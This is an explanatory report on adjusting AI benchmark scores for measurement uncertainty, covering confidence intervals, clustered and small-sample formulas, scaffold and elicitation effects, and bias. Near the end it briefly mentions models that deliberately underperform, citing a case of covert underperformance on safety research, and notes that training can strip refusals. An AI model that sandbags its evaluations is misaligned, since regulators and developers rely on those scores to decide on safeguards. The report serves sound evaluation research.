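# Adjusting AI capability scores for measurement uncertainty

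## What a capability score is and why it may need adjusting

A capability score is a number that summarises how well an AI system did on a set of test tasks. It might be the share of exam questions that a language model answered correctly, or the share of programming jobs that it finished. Developers publish these scores, and other people act on them. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) points out that the European Union uses performance on benchmarks (fixed, reusable sets of test tasks) to classify models by risk under Article 51 of its AI Act. Claims based on benchmarks also increasingly influence where investors put money and which models organisations install in critical systems.

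Every capability score is an estimate. The same model would probably get a different score if it were tested again with other questions of the same kind or with different software around it. Anyone who acts on a score therefore has to decide whether to use it as is, lower it or raise it.

Measurement specialists normally treat a result as a measured value together with its uncertainty. The *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which is run by eight international standards and science bodies, takes this approach and describes measurement as something people do to support decisions. AI scores have often been reported without their uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) remarked that error bars were still noticeably missing from ordinary question-and-answer tests.

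### How a test produces a score

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides benchmark evaluation into three stages: defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Each stage involves choices that can change the final score.

Evaluators first decide what ability they want to measure, then look for questions that require it. One popular benchmark, GPQA, consists of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates answer only 65% of them correctly. A high score is decent evidence that a model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in these three sciences. Developers have also cited high scores as evidence of graduate-level reasoning in general, but Salaudeen and colleagues find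 that the scores largely do not support that claim.

Evaluators then write the prompt, choose how much reasoning the model may do before it answers, and decide which tools it gets. A scaffold is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions during a task. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, warns that weak elicitation hides abilities the model has. It also warns that tuning elicitation on the same questions used for the reported score can make the model look better than it is. The network counts this second error among the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests tuning on 70% to 80% of the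 questions and keeping the rest for the final score.

Then the model attempts the tasks, preferably several times each, because its answers vary. This happens even at a sampling temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from the choice of words, because the provider's computers process requests in changing batches. A program grades the answers against a key. If the task can't be graded with a key, a second language model grades the answers against written criteria, and evaluators should compare a sample of its grades with human ones.

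A capability score can depend on how the evaluator combines repeated attempts at the same question. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on half of its attempts. If the evaluator takes the mean over attempts, the question contributes 0.5 to the score. If the evaluator counts the question as solved when any one of four independent attempts succeeds, it contributes about 0.94 on average. Both methods are legitimate, but the first measures how often the model succeeds, while the second measures whether it can succeed within a few tries.

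Having this many choices makes it hard to compare any two scores, as the research group Epoch AI has complained. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report standard errors or intervals with their results, but its advice doesn't cover how to interpret those results, which is left to the reader.

### Chance error and bias

Suppose a commuter times the walk to the station on five mornings and takes the average. Traffic lights slow the walk more on some mornings than others, so the average will be a little off, in a direction nobody can predict. Averaging over fifty mornings would reduce this chance error.

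Suppose a bathroom scale adds two kilograms to every reading. If its owner steps on it a hundred times and averages the readings, the average will still be two kilograms too high. This kind of error is called bias. It pushes results in one direction, and taking more measurements does not reduce it.

A capability score depends partly on chance, both in which questions the test includes and in how well the model happens to answer them. Together, these two sources of variation are usually called sampling noise. Miller treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions, and splits the model's score on each question into its average performance on that question and a random remainder. Asking more questions reduces both kinds of noise, while repeating the same questions reduces only the noise in the answers.

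How much noise matters depends on what the score is meant to estimate. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the broader population of similar questions. Estimates of the second have wider intervals because they must account for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed set even when there is only weak evidence that they differ across the broader population. Most people who act on a score care about the broader population, since they will never ask the model the benchmark's own questions.

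Bias in AI testing has more sources than a bathroom scale does. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, write the result on question *i* as

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the observed result, $\theta_i$ is the model's underlying ability on that question and $\epsilon_i$ is chance. The other terms are systematic shifts: $s$ comes from the wording of the question, $r$ from settings such as the sampling temperature, and $g$ from context such as the standing instructions that the model receives. The dots stand for any other systematic shifts. A longer test averages out $\epsilon_i$ but not the shifts from settings or context, because the evaluator normally uses the same settings and context for every question. Shifts from wording would tend to cancel if benchmark builders drew each wording at random from all the natural ways to ask the question,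 but they usually write each question once, by hand, so the shifts may not cancel.

In 2026, ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games, gave an unusually large example of how much a score can depend on the test setup. OpenAI was puzzled by the low scores of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the score tripled after it enabled two settings, one that retained the model's earlier reasoning and one that let the model compact its history. In September, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested a newer model and reported a score of 62.7% with the standard scaffold in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's scaffold (also called a harness), as Constantin reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). Adding more puzzles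 to the test would not have closed this 37-point gap, because the gap came from the change of scaffold.

Whether 62.7% is a biased score depends on what it is meant to estimate. It is far too low as an estimate of the best the model can do, but it may be exactly right as an estimate of how the model does in the same set-up as its competitors.

Other biases are easier to miss. Engineers at the AI developer Anthropic studied Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line tasks, and found that when a strict memory limit leaves no headroom, a brief spike in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Such faults lower scores, and rerunning the test under the same limit will not reveal them.

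### One score, two decisions

A model that answers 156 of 200 questions correctly scores 78%. This is the point estimate, the single best figure computed from the test before any adjustment.

The standard error is the typical distance, due to chance, between a point estimate and the value it estimates. For a score of 78% on 200 unrelated questions with right-or-wrong answers, the standard error is 2.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, from 72.3% to 83.7%. The "95%" means that if evaluators repeatedly drew fresh sets of 200 questions and built an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value.

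Many decisions depend only on whether the true value is at least a certain level, or only on whether it could be that high. One-sided 95% bounds are useful for these decisions. The lower bound is 73.2% and the upper bound is 82.8%. Both are closer to 78% than the ends of the interval are, because each bound puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side, while the interval splits it between two.

A threshold is the score at which a rule, contract or policy requires a different action. For example, a threshold might be 80% on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. A drug company wants to buy an assistant whose true score is at least 80%. A regulator believes that a model with a true score of 80% could give real help to someone making a pathogen, so it requires extra safeguards at that score and above.

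The buyer and the regulator are both careful, so they adjust the same 78% score in opposite directions. The buyer looks at the lower bound and cannot rely on the model, because the true score could be as low as 73.2%. The true score could also be as high as 82.8%, the upper bound, so the regulator cannot rule the danger out.

| | Point estimate | Figure a cautious reader uses | Position against the 80% threshold |
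|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer who needs 80% | 78% | 73.2% | Cannot rely on the model |
| Regulator who fears 80% | 78% | 82.8% | Cannot rule out the danger |

In this case the adjustment changes only the regulator's decision, since the buyer would have turned the model down at 78% anyway. If the model had answered 164 questions correctly, for a score of 82%, the adjustment would have changed only the buyer's decision. The buyer would have accepted the model on the unadjusted score but refused it after the adjustment, and the regulator would have acted in either case. With 200 questions and these bounds, any result from 150 to 168 correct answers gives neither of them the assurance they want.

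The same point can be expressed as a probability, using the standard calculation in JCGM (2012) for judging measured items against limits. If the test is the only information about the model, and the remaining uncertainty follows a bell curve, the probability that the true score reaches 80% is about 25%. That is much too low for a buyer who needs 80% and much too high for a regulator who fears it.

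Engineers and police officers have long handled this by setting the measured value at which they act some distance from the limit. Metrologists call this distance a guard band. In one of JCGM's examples, a metal container must withstand a pressure of at least 490 kilopascals, so a careful buyer wants a measured strength well above that. A measurement of 509.7, with a standard uncertainty of 8.6, gives 99% confidence that the container meets the requirement. In another example, police use a radar with an uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h, and want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding before they write a ticket. They should write one only if the measured speed is at least 107 km/h. In both cases the margin makes one mistake rarer and the opposite mistake more common, wherever it is set.

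The speeding example also shows that a reader's job title does not determine whether a score should be adjusted up or down. Police enforce a rule against a danger, just as the regulator does, yet their margin favours the driver because they consider a wrongful ticket the worse error. An AI regulator who reasoned the same way would demand safeguards only once the *lower* bound passed 80%, and a model scoring 78% would fall well short of that. A conservative adjustment guards against the worse mistake. That usually means adjusting upward for a danger and downward for a promise of performance, but someone has to decide which mistake is worse. How bad each mistake would be also affects how large the margin should be.

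### The general form of an adjusted score

Any adjustment to a capability score has the same general form:

**adjusted score = point estimate + correction for known bias ± margin for what is unknown**

The correction can be positive or negative, and it does not depend on what the reader will use the score for. Suppose someone checks the 200 answers and finds that the grading program marked four correct ones as wrong. The correction is +2 points, and the score becomes 80% for both the buyer and the regulator.

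The margin depends on what the score is for. After the correction, the buyer still subtracts a margin and the regulator still adds one. With the earlier one-sided bounds, the buyer gets 75.3% and the regulator gets 84.7%. These margins cover only sampling noise. If the scaffold was clumsy, or if the model had seen some of the questions in training, the margin should be larger or the correction different, but we cannot tell by how much from the 200 marked answers. JCGM warns that leaving out an important source of uncertainty can lead to wrong decisions about whether something meets its limit.

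Errors are hard to adjust for when people think they know the direction but don't know the size. Including such an error in the correction makes the adjusted score look more exact than it is. If the error is included in the margin instead, a reader may add to the score when the evidence favours subtracting from it. Much of the disagreement about adjustment concerns these errors, and there are four competing views.

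One view is that the statistical interval should set the adjustment, because evaluators can calculate it from the test itself in a way others can check. Another is that scores should be raised because tests understate capability, since evaluators seldom elicit a model's best possible performance. A third is that scores should be lowered because tests overstate capability, for example when test questions have leaked into the training data. Some researchers want evaluators to define what they are measuring before they adjust anything because, as Jo and Wilson argue, a score is already an inference that presupposes some theory of what it means to be capable.

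## The view that the statistical interval should set the adjustment

The simplest way to decide how far to adjust a score is to base the adjustment on the test's own data. Evaluators report every score with a confidence interval, and whoever acts on the score uses the end that guards against the worse mistake, as the buyer and the regulator did with the score of 78%. Nobody has to decide how suspicious to be, because two people who apply the same formula to the same answers get the same margin. A developer who thinks the margin is too large can shrink it by paying for a longer test.

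Current practice largely follows Miller, an Anthropic researcher whose November 2024 paper applied formulas from other experimental sciences to tests of language models. Miller explains how to calculate intervals but gives no rule about which end of the interval to act on. That part of the view comes from the older practice of guard bands.

### Standard errors and related questions

For questions with right-or-wrong answers, the standard error is

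$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the share of correct answers and $n$ is the number of questions. This is the formula behind the 2.9 points for a score of 78% on 200 questions. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many questions, so the same score on 800 questions would have a standard error of about 1.5 points.

The formula works only if the questions are unrelated, and on many tests they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about just 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several questions wrong at once, so the tenth question about a passage adds much less information than the first. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups:

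$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g} D_g^2}$$

Here $D_g$ is the model's total score on the questions in group *g*, minus the total it would have got at its average score per question. If the model tends to get most of a group right or most of it wrong, these differences are large and the standard error grows. If the questions are unrelated, good and bad results within a group largely cancel, and the standard error is about the same as with the ordinary formula.

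Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three tests: DROP, RACE-H (another reading test) and MGSM (school mathematics problems that each appear in several languages).

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

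On these figures, DROP's 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 unrelated ones. A buyer who wants a one-sided 95% lower bound should subtract 2.2 points from a DROP score, rather than the 0.7 given by the ordinary formula. Correcting for grouped questions hardly matters for RACE-H. The ordinary formula doesn't show which case applies, so someone has to notice that the questions come in groups.

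### Chance in the questions and chance in the answers

Miller writes the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) as the sum of the two kinds of sampling noise, one from the questions and one from the answers:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

Here $x$ is the model's average score on a question, so $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ measures how much that average differs between questions. The other term, $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$, is the average variance in the model's scores on repeated attempts at the same question. If the model answers every question $K$ times and the evaluator averages the results, this term shrinks to $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K$, but $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ stays the same.

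Suppose the questions are evenly spread in difficulty, so that the model's chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Then $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and the scatter is 1/6. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. On a 200-question test, the standard error would fall from 3.5 points with one answer per question to 2.2 with ten, and would never go below about 2.0.

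Miller advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero to remove the scatter. If the questions in the example above are true-or-false, the model at temperature zero would always get a question right if its chance had been above one half and always get it wrong otherwise. The scatter disappears, but $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ triples to 1/4, so the total variance stays the same, and repeated answers become useless. The change can also introduce bias. If the model's chances had run from one third to 1, its expected score would rise from 67% to 75% even though the model itself had not changed.

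In practice, setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the scatter. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. They ran each combination of three open-weight models, two scaffolds and two temperatures ten times on the 500 software-repair tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. With the same settings, an agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the spread was no smaller at temperature zero.

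Small differences early in a run can decide its outcome. In two runs at temperature zero, a model produced the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) before its phrasing differed slightly. In one run it then searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task. Many published improvements are based on one run, but Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a one-point improvement about 36.

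Rerunning an agent on the same tasks still measures only part of the noise. One of the agents, DeepSWE-preview in the scaffold R2E-Gym, averaged 34.4% across runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a single run with that score on 500 tasks. The choice of tasks must therefore contribute about as much variance as the variation between runs, and an interval based on reruns alone would be almost 30% too narrow for a claim about software repair in general.

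The same agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% of them on all five. A regulator worried about an attacker who will keep trying may care most about the 52.9%, while a buyer who needs the agent to work every time may care most about the 15.5%. Both figures are well outside the 95% interval around 34.4%, which runs from about 30% to 39%. The interval is a sensible margin only after someone has chosen which of these quantities to estimate.

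### Comparing two models

Buyers often need to know whether a new model is better than the one they have, and for this they need an interval on the difference between two scores. If both models answered the same questions, Miller recommends a paired comparison, with the standard error

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so $r$ is usually positive and the last term reduces the error.

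If two models each have a standard error of 2.9 points, the standard error of the difference is 4.1 points when we ignore the pairing, but 2.9 when we account for it and the correlation is 0.5. If the new model scored five points higher, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its lead would be just above zero with pairing and almost two points below zero without it. A cautious buyer looking at the same answers would therefore switch to the new model if the analysis used the pairing and keep the old one if it didn't.

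Even paired comparisons need long tests. With a correlation of 0.5 and no scatter in the answers, Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. With realistic scatter, a 198-question test can reliably detect only differences of at least 13.2 points if each model answers each question once, or 7.5 points if each answers ten times.

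In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025), a researcher at Meta, checked how these quantities behave on real tests. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks, using millions of individual answers. For each pair, Wang measured the total noise in the difference between their scores. Where the models had answered the same questions repeatedly, Wang also separated the noise due to the questions from the noise due to the answers.

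On most benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two similar models' scores was about the same as the standard error of either score alone, which is what the formula gives for a correlation near 0.5. Readers who have only a published table can therefore use one model's standard error to judge the gap between two similar models. If a model scores 70% on 500 tasks, its standard error is about 2 points, so a rival needs a lead of roughly 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

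Wang also found that in paired comparisons the noise from answers is usually larger than the noise from questions, because much of the difference in difficulty between questions cancels out. Repeated answers are therefore unusually good value. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models that score around 50% need to differ by this much for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level:

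| Method | Smallest significant difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2–4 |

Whether the answers or the questions contribute more noise depends on the settings. On CRUXEval, another coding test, the answers contributed more at a temperature of 0.8, and the questions contributed more at 0.2. Wang studied only tests whose questions have correct answers and did not adjust for related questions, so the rule of thumb would probably understate the uncertainty on a test like DROP.

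### Why small tests need a different formula

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of a score relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many important tests are too small to rely on the theorem. Hard, realistic tasks are expensive to write and check, so newer benchmarks often have tens of questions per task, while older ones had thousands. AIME, a popular mathematics competition, has 15 problems per exam.

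Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with known true scores and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true score. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should. It did worse on smaller tests.

They recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval contains every true score that would make the observed result reasonably unsurprising. The usual formula estimates the noise from the observed score, whereas Wilson's works out the noise separately for each possible true score. The result is

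$$\frac{\hat{\theta} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm \frac{z}{2n}\sqrt{4n\hat{\theta}(1-\hat{\theta}) + z^2}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat{\theta}$ is the observed score and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every true score from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and updates on the answers. After 29 correct answers and one wrong one, the updated probabilities follow a Beta(30, 2) distribution, and cutting 2.5% off each end gives the interval.

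The three methods give noticeably different results for a score of 29 out of 30. The point estimate is 96.7% and the usual standard error is 3.3 points, so the usual interval extends 6.4 points to either side and goes past 100%. The Wilson interval is centred on 91.4% and extends 8.0 points to either side.

| Method | 95% interval | One-sided 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 90.2% to 103.1% | 91.3% |
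| Wilson | 83.3% to 99.4% | 86.4% |
| Bayesian | 83.3% to 99.2% | 85.6% |

A buyer who needs a true score of 90% would accept the model on the usual formula and refuse it on either of the others. A regulator would look at the upper bound instead. If a model completes one of 30 dangerous tasks, and a true success rate of 10% would trigger extra safeguards, the usual upper bound of 8.7% would lead the regulator to do nothing. The Wilson bound of 13.6% and the Bayesian bound of 14.4% would both trigger the safeguards. Near the ends of the scale, the usual formula makes both the buyer and the regulator less careful than they meant to be.

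The usual formula for the standard error fails when a model completes none of 30 tasks. It gives exactly zero, as if the test had proved that the model could never succeed, while the one-sided Wilson bound allows a true success rate of up to 8.3%. The choice of formula matters much less on a longer test with a score that isn't close to 0% or 100%. For 156 correct answers out of 200, the Wilson interval is 71.8% to 83.2%, only about half a point lower than the usual interval.

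Bowyer and colleagues found that when small tests also have related questions, even the clustered formula produces intervals that are too narrow. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that included the groups contained the true score as often as they should. The comparison somewhat favored the Bayesian method, since the simulated scores came from the distribution it assumed. When the researchers repeated the simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones.

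A Bayesian analysis also gives the probability that the true score meets a given threshold, which people making decisions often want. For a result of 29 out of 30, the probability that the true score is at least 90% is about 83%, given the starting assumption. A confidence interval doesn't provide this probability, although readers often treat it as if it did.

### Fixed questions or the wider population

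The right interval also depends on whether the score is meant to estimate accuracy on the fixed questions or across the wider population of questions. In the full NIST report behind this distinction, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) estimate both for 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

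In the earlier example of 200 questions of evenly spread difficulty, ten answers per question give a standard error of 0.9 points for the fixed questions and 2.2 for the wider population. More repeats could bring the 0.9 arbitrarily close to zero but would hardly change the 2.2. The usual formula is valid for the wider population, but its intervals are too wide for the fixed questions because they include variation from the choice of questions.

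Keller and colleagues estimate accuracy on the fixed questions directly from repeated answers. For the wider population they also use a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields. In its simplest form, such a model is

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = a_m + b_i$$

where $p_{mi}$ is the chance that language model *m* answers question *i* correctly, $a_m$ is the language model's ability and $b_i$ is how easy the question is. The analyst treats the values of $b_i$ as draws from a bell curve and estimates its spread from the data. To get accuracy on the wider population, the analyst averages $p_{mi}$ over the whole curve, including levels of difficulty that no question on the test happened to have.

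On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods gave similar point estimates for the wider population, but their intervals differed in width. Simple averages gave the widest intervals, repeated answers narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. The extra precision depends on assumptions about the questions, and analysts can check some of those assumptions against the data.

Evaluators can also use the mixed model to see where more testing would help. NIST gives the example of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. "Penguins in a Table" consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on each penguin question than on each logic question, but their performance varied more across the penguin questions. To narrow the interval, an evaluator would therefore lean towards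 writing more penguin questions and repeating the logic questions.

Accuracy on the fixed questions is the right target in a few cases. Wang mentions driving theory tests with published questions, which candidates are supposed to memorise, and famous unsolved problems, where one success is impressive whatever the sample size. Another case might be a regulator concerned about one dangerous procedure.

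NIST's companion guide to running benchmarks, AI 800-2, appears to remain a draft. NIST released it in January 2026 as an initial public draft of voluntary practices and took comments until 31 March. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was still referring readers to it for advice on testing agents.

### How many benchmarks report uncertainty

For years, few people who built benchmarks did any of this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search and screening by a language model narrowed 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 to 522. From these, 29 experts selected 445 and answered a set of questions about each. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to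 compare results.

The review is limited because it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference, and because a single expert did the main reading for most articles. It also ends in the year Miller's paper appeared, so the 16% describes the practice Miller was trying to change rather than how researchers responded to the paper.

More recent evidence suggests that reporting is still patchy. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) notes that SWE-bench reports scores with no interval, and that several other benchmarks report intervals that reflect only reruns of the same tasks. OpenAI reports similar intervals in the system cards that accompany its models, and warns there that they can be too narrow. Readers therefore need to check what went into an interval before acting on either end of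 it.

### When a precise score is wrong

The main objection to this view is that an interval covers only chance error. A longer test narrows the interval without reducing bias, so a score can be very precise and still wrong. In that case, a reader who acts on the end of the interval gets almost no protection from the bias.

Messing measured this effect with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two model answers is better. Messing had three language models judge 4,676 of these contests, using five differently worded prompts, and took the average over all the judges and prompts as the true value. A 95% interval based on one judge and one prompt worked reasonably well with 100 contests, but with 2,000 it contained the true value only 78% of the time. The extra contests narrowed the interval around the result for that judge and prompt, which differed slightly from the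 average.

Supporters of intervals can respond by widening them. Messing's method, called total evaluation error, treats the choice of prompt and judge as further sources of variance. Leaving out the interactions between them, the variance of a score becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{questions}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompts}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judges}}}{M}$$

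for $N$ questions, $V$ prompts and $M$ judges. With a single prompt and a single judge, the last two terms stay at full size however many questions there are. The evaluator can estimate them from a small pilot study and reduce them by using several prompts and judges.

The correction can be large. In Messing's studies of safety ratings and political leanings, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected margin would be roughly two to three times as wide. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular items for another 16.7%. Using three prompts and three judges cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

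Scaffolds can be treated in the same way. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, calculates its intervals from reruns of the same 89 tasks. Messing reanalysed 17 of its models. The published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but every pair overlapped once the intervals also reflected the choice of tasks and scaffold. A buyer should therefore not pay much extra for the model one place higher, although overlap doesn't prove that two models are equally good.

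This is a good answer to the objection when the evaluator can list the reasonable ways to run the test and try several of them. But someone has to decide what belongs on the list. Messing tried five prompts on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. With four of them, scores ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, and prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance. The fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before the model gave its answer. Messing excluded that prompt because it changed the task. Including it and marking the cut-off responses wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts to 70%. Excluding it seems right, but that was a judgement, and it affected the interval far more than the choice between Wilson and Bayes would on a test of that length.

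Miller's formulas treat a test's questions as a random sample from a large population, but Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmarks used any random sampling, and only 7.0% relied on it entirely. Many used whatever questions were easy to obtain. The formulas still produce an interval for such a test, but the questions may not resemble the population the reader cares about, and adding more from the same source won't fix that.

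Widening the interval also doesn't correct an error that every version of the test shares. If all three judges prefer long answers, averaging their scores won't remove that bias. If a model saw the questions during training, rewording the prompt may not remove the advantage, and if every scaffold is poorly designed, the model will look weak in all of them. Messing accepts that the method measures only how reliable the scores are, and that it takes outside evidence, such as human ratings, to find out whether the judges are correct or whether the test covers the right ability. The same limit applies to intervals on time horizons, which express capability as the length of task a model can complete.

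The statistical interval doesn't show the size or direction of a bias that nobody has measured. A regulator who adds the usual margin to a score may therefore still underestimate the model's ability, and a buyer who subtracts the margin may still overestimate it.

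## The view that tests miss capability and scores should be adjusted upward

Researchers who test models for dangerous abilities usually think the unmeasured bias makes their scores too low. A test shows what one team got out of a model with the prompts, tools and time it had. Another team that tries harder may get more, and can always reuse the first team's method if it doesn't, so the score is a lower bound on the model's dangerous ability.

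Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. If a model exploits a security flaw during a test, evaluators know it can exploit flaws of that kind. They learn much less from a failure, because they have no principled way to tell whether they drew out everything the model could do. A better scaffold or further training might turn the failure into a success.

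A test score is a reliable lower bound on capability only for tasks like those on the test. A model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions should do about as well on more questions from the same source, but the targets of real attacks don't come from that source. Still, company safety policies and the EU's AI Act tie extra safeguards to what a model can do, so a dangerous model can go without those safeguards if testers miss an ability.

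The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test drew out and the best the model could be made to give. "Best" depends on who is trying, so it helps to write the gap as

$$G(b) = S^*(b) - S_{\text{test}}$$

where $S^*(b)$ is the highest score anyone could get from the model with a budget $b$ of money, skill and time. $S^*$ never falls as $b$ grows, because someone with a larger budget can still use the cheaper method. It may creep up, or it may jump when someone finds a better scaffold. Anyone who wants to adjust a score upward has to choose a value of $b$, and then estimate $S^*$ without having spent that much.

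### Where the gap comes from

Some of the gap comes from simple faults. A model may put its answer in the wrong format, give up too early or lack a tool that any real user would have. People who want the model to succeed will notice such problems and fix them, but an evaluator running hundreds of tasks may not look for them.

The two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 fixed faults of this kind. OpenAI found that the standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With both faults fixed, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a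 standardised setup keeps comparisons fair, but a regulator isn't trying to rank models.

Attackers can also try many times. If a model succeeds on 5% of independent attempts at a task, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 attempts will succeed, which is enough for an attacker who can recognise a success and tolerate the failures. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, and about 0.72 after it recalculated the score to allow several attempts.

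This arithmetic exaggerates the gain when applied to an average over tasks of different difficulty. If the coding agent that averaged 34.4% on SWE-bench Verified had had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts. It actually solved 52.9%, because it failed many tasks on every attempt.

More computing time per answer usually raises scores too, though not always. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at six levels of reasoning effort, with its standard scaffold and with one adapted to OpenAI's models. The adapted scaffold preserves reasoning and summarises history, as OpenAI's scaffold did in July.

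| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard scaffold, the score rose by 45 points between low and maximum reasoning effort, although low effort did worse than none. Effort hardly affected the score with the adapted scaffold. An evaluator who only raised the reasoning effort would have found part of the gap, and could not have told from the standard runs how much remained.

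A model may also score near zero on a test of a dangerous capability it fully has, because it refuses harmful requests. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, trained to go along with any request. This precaution is sensible because, according to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a developer needs very few training examples to remove refusals, and an attacker who can train the model may need no more.

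Even a helpful-only model may not use its best method. Models learn much of what they do by imitating people, and the human way of doing a task may not suit them. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to copy the experts could make them worse. Models may also underperform on purpose. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz (2026) treats a case involving a leading model as a serious warning.

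### How large the measured gaps are

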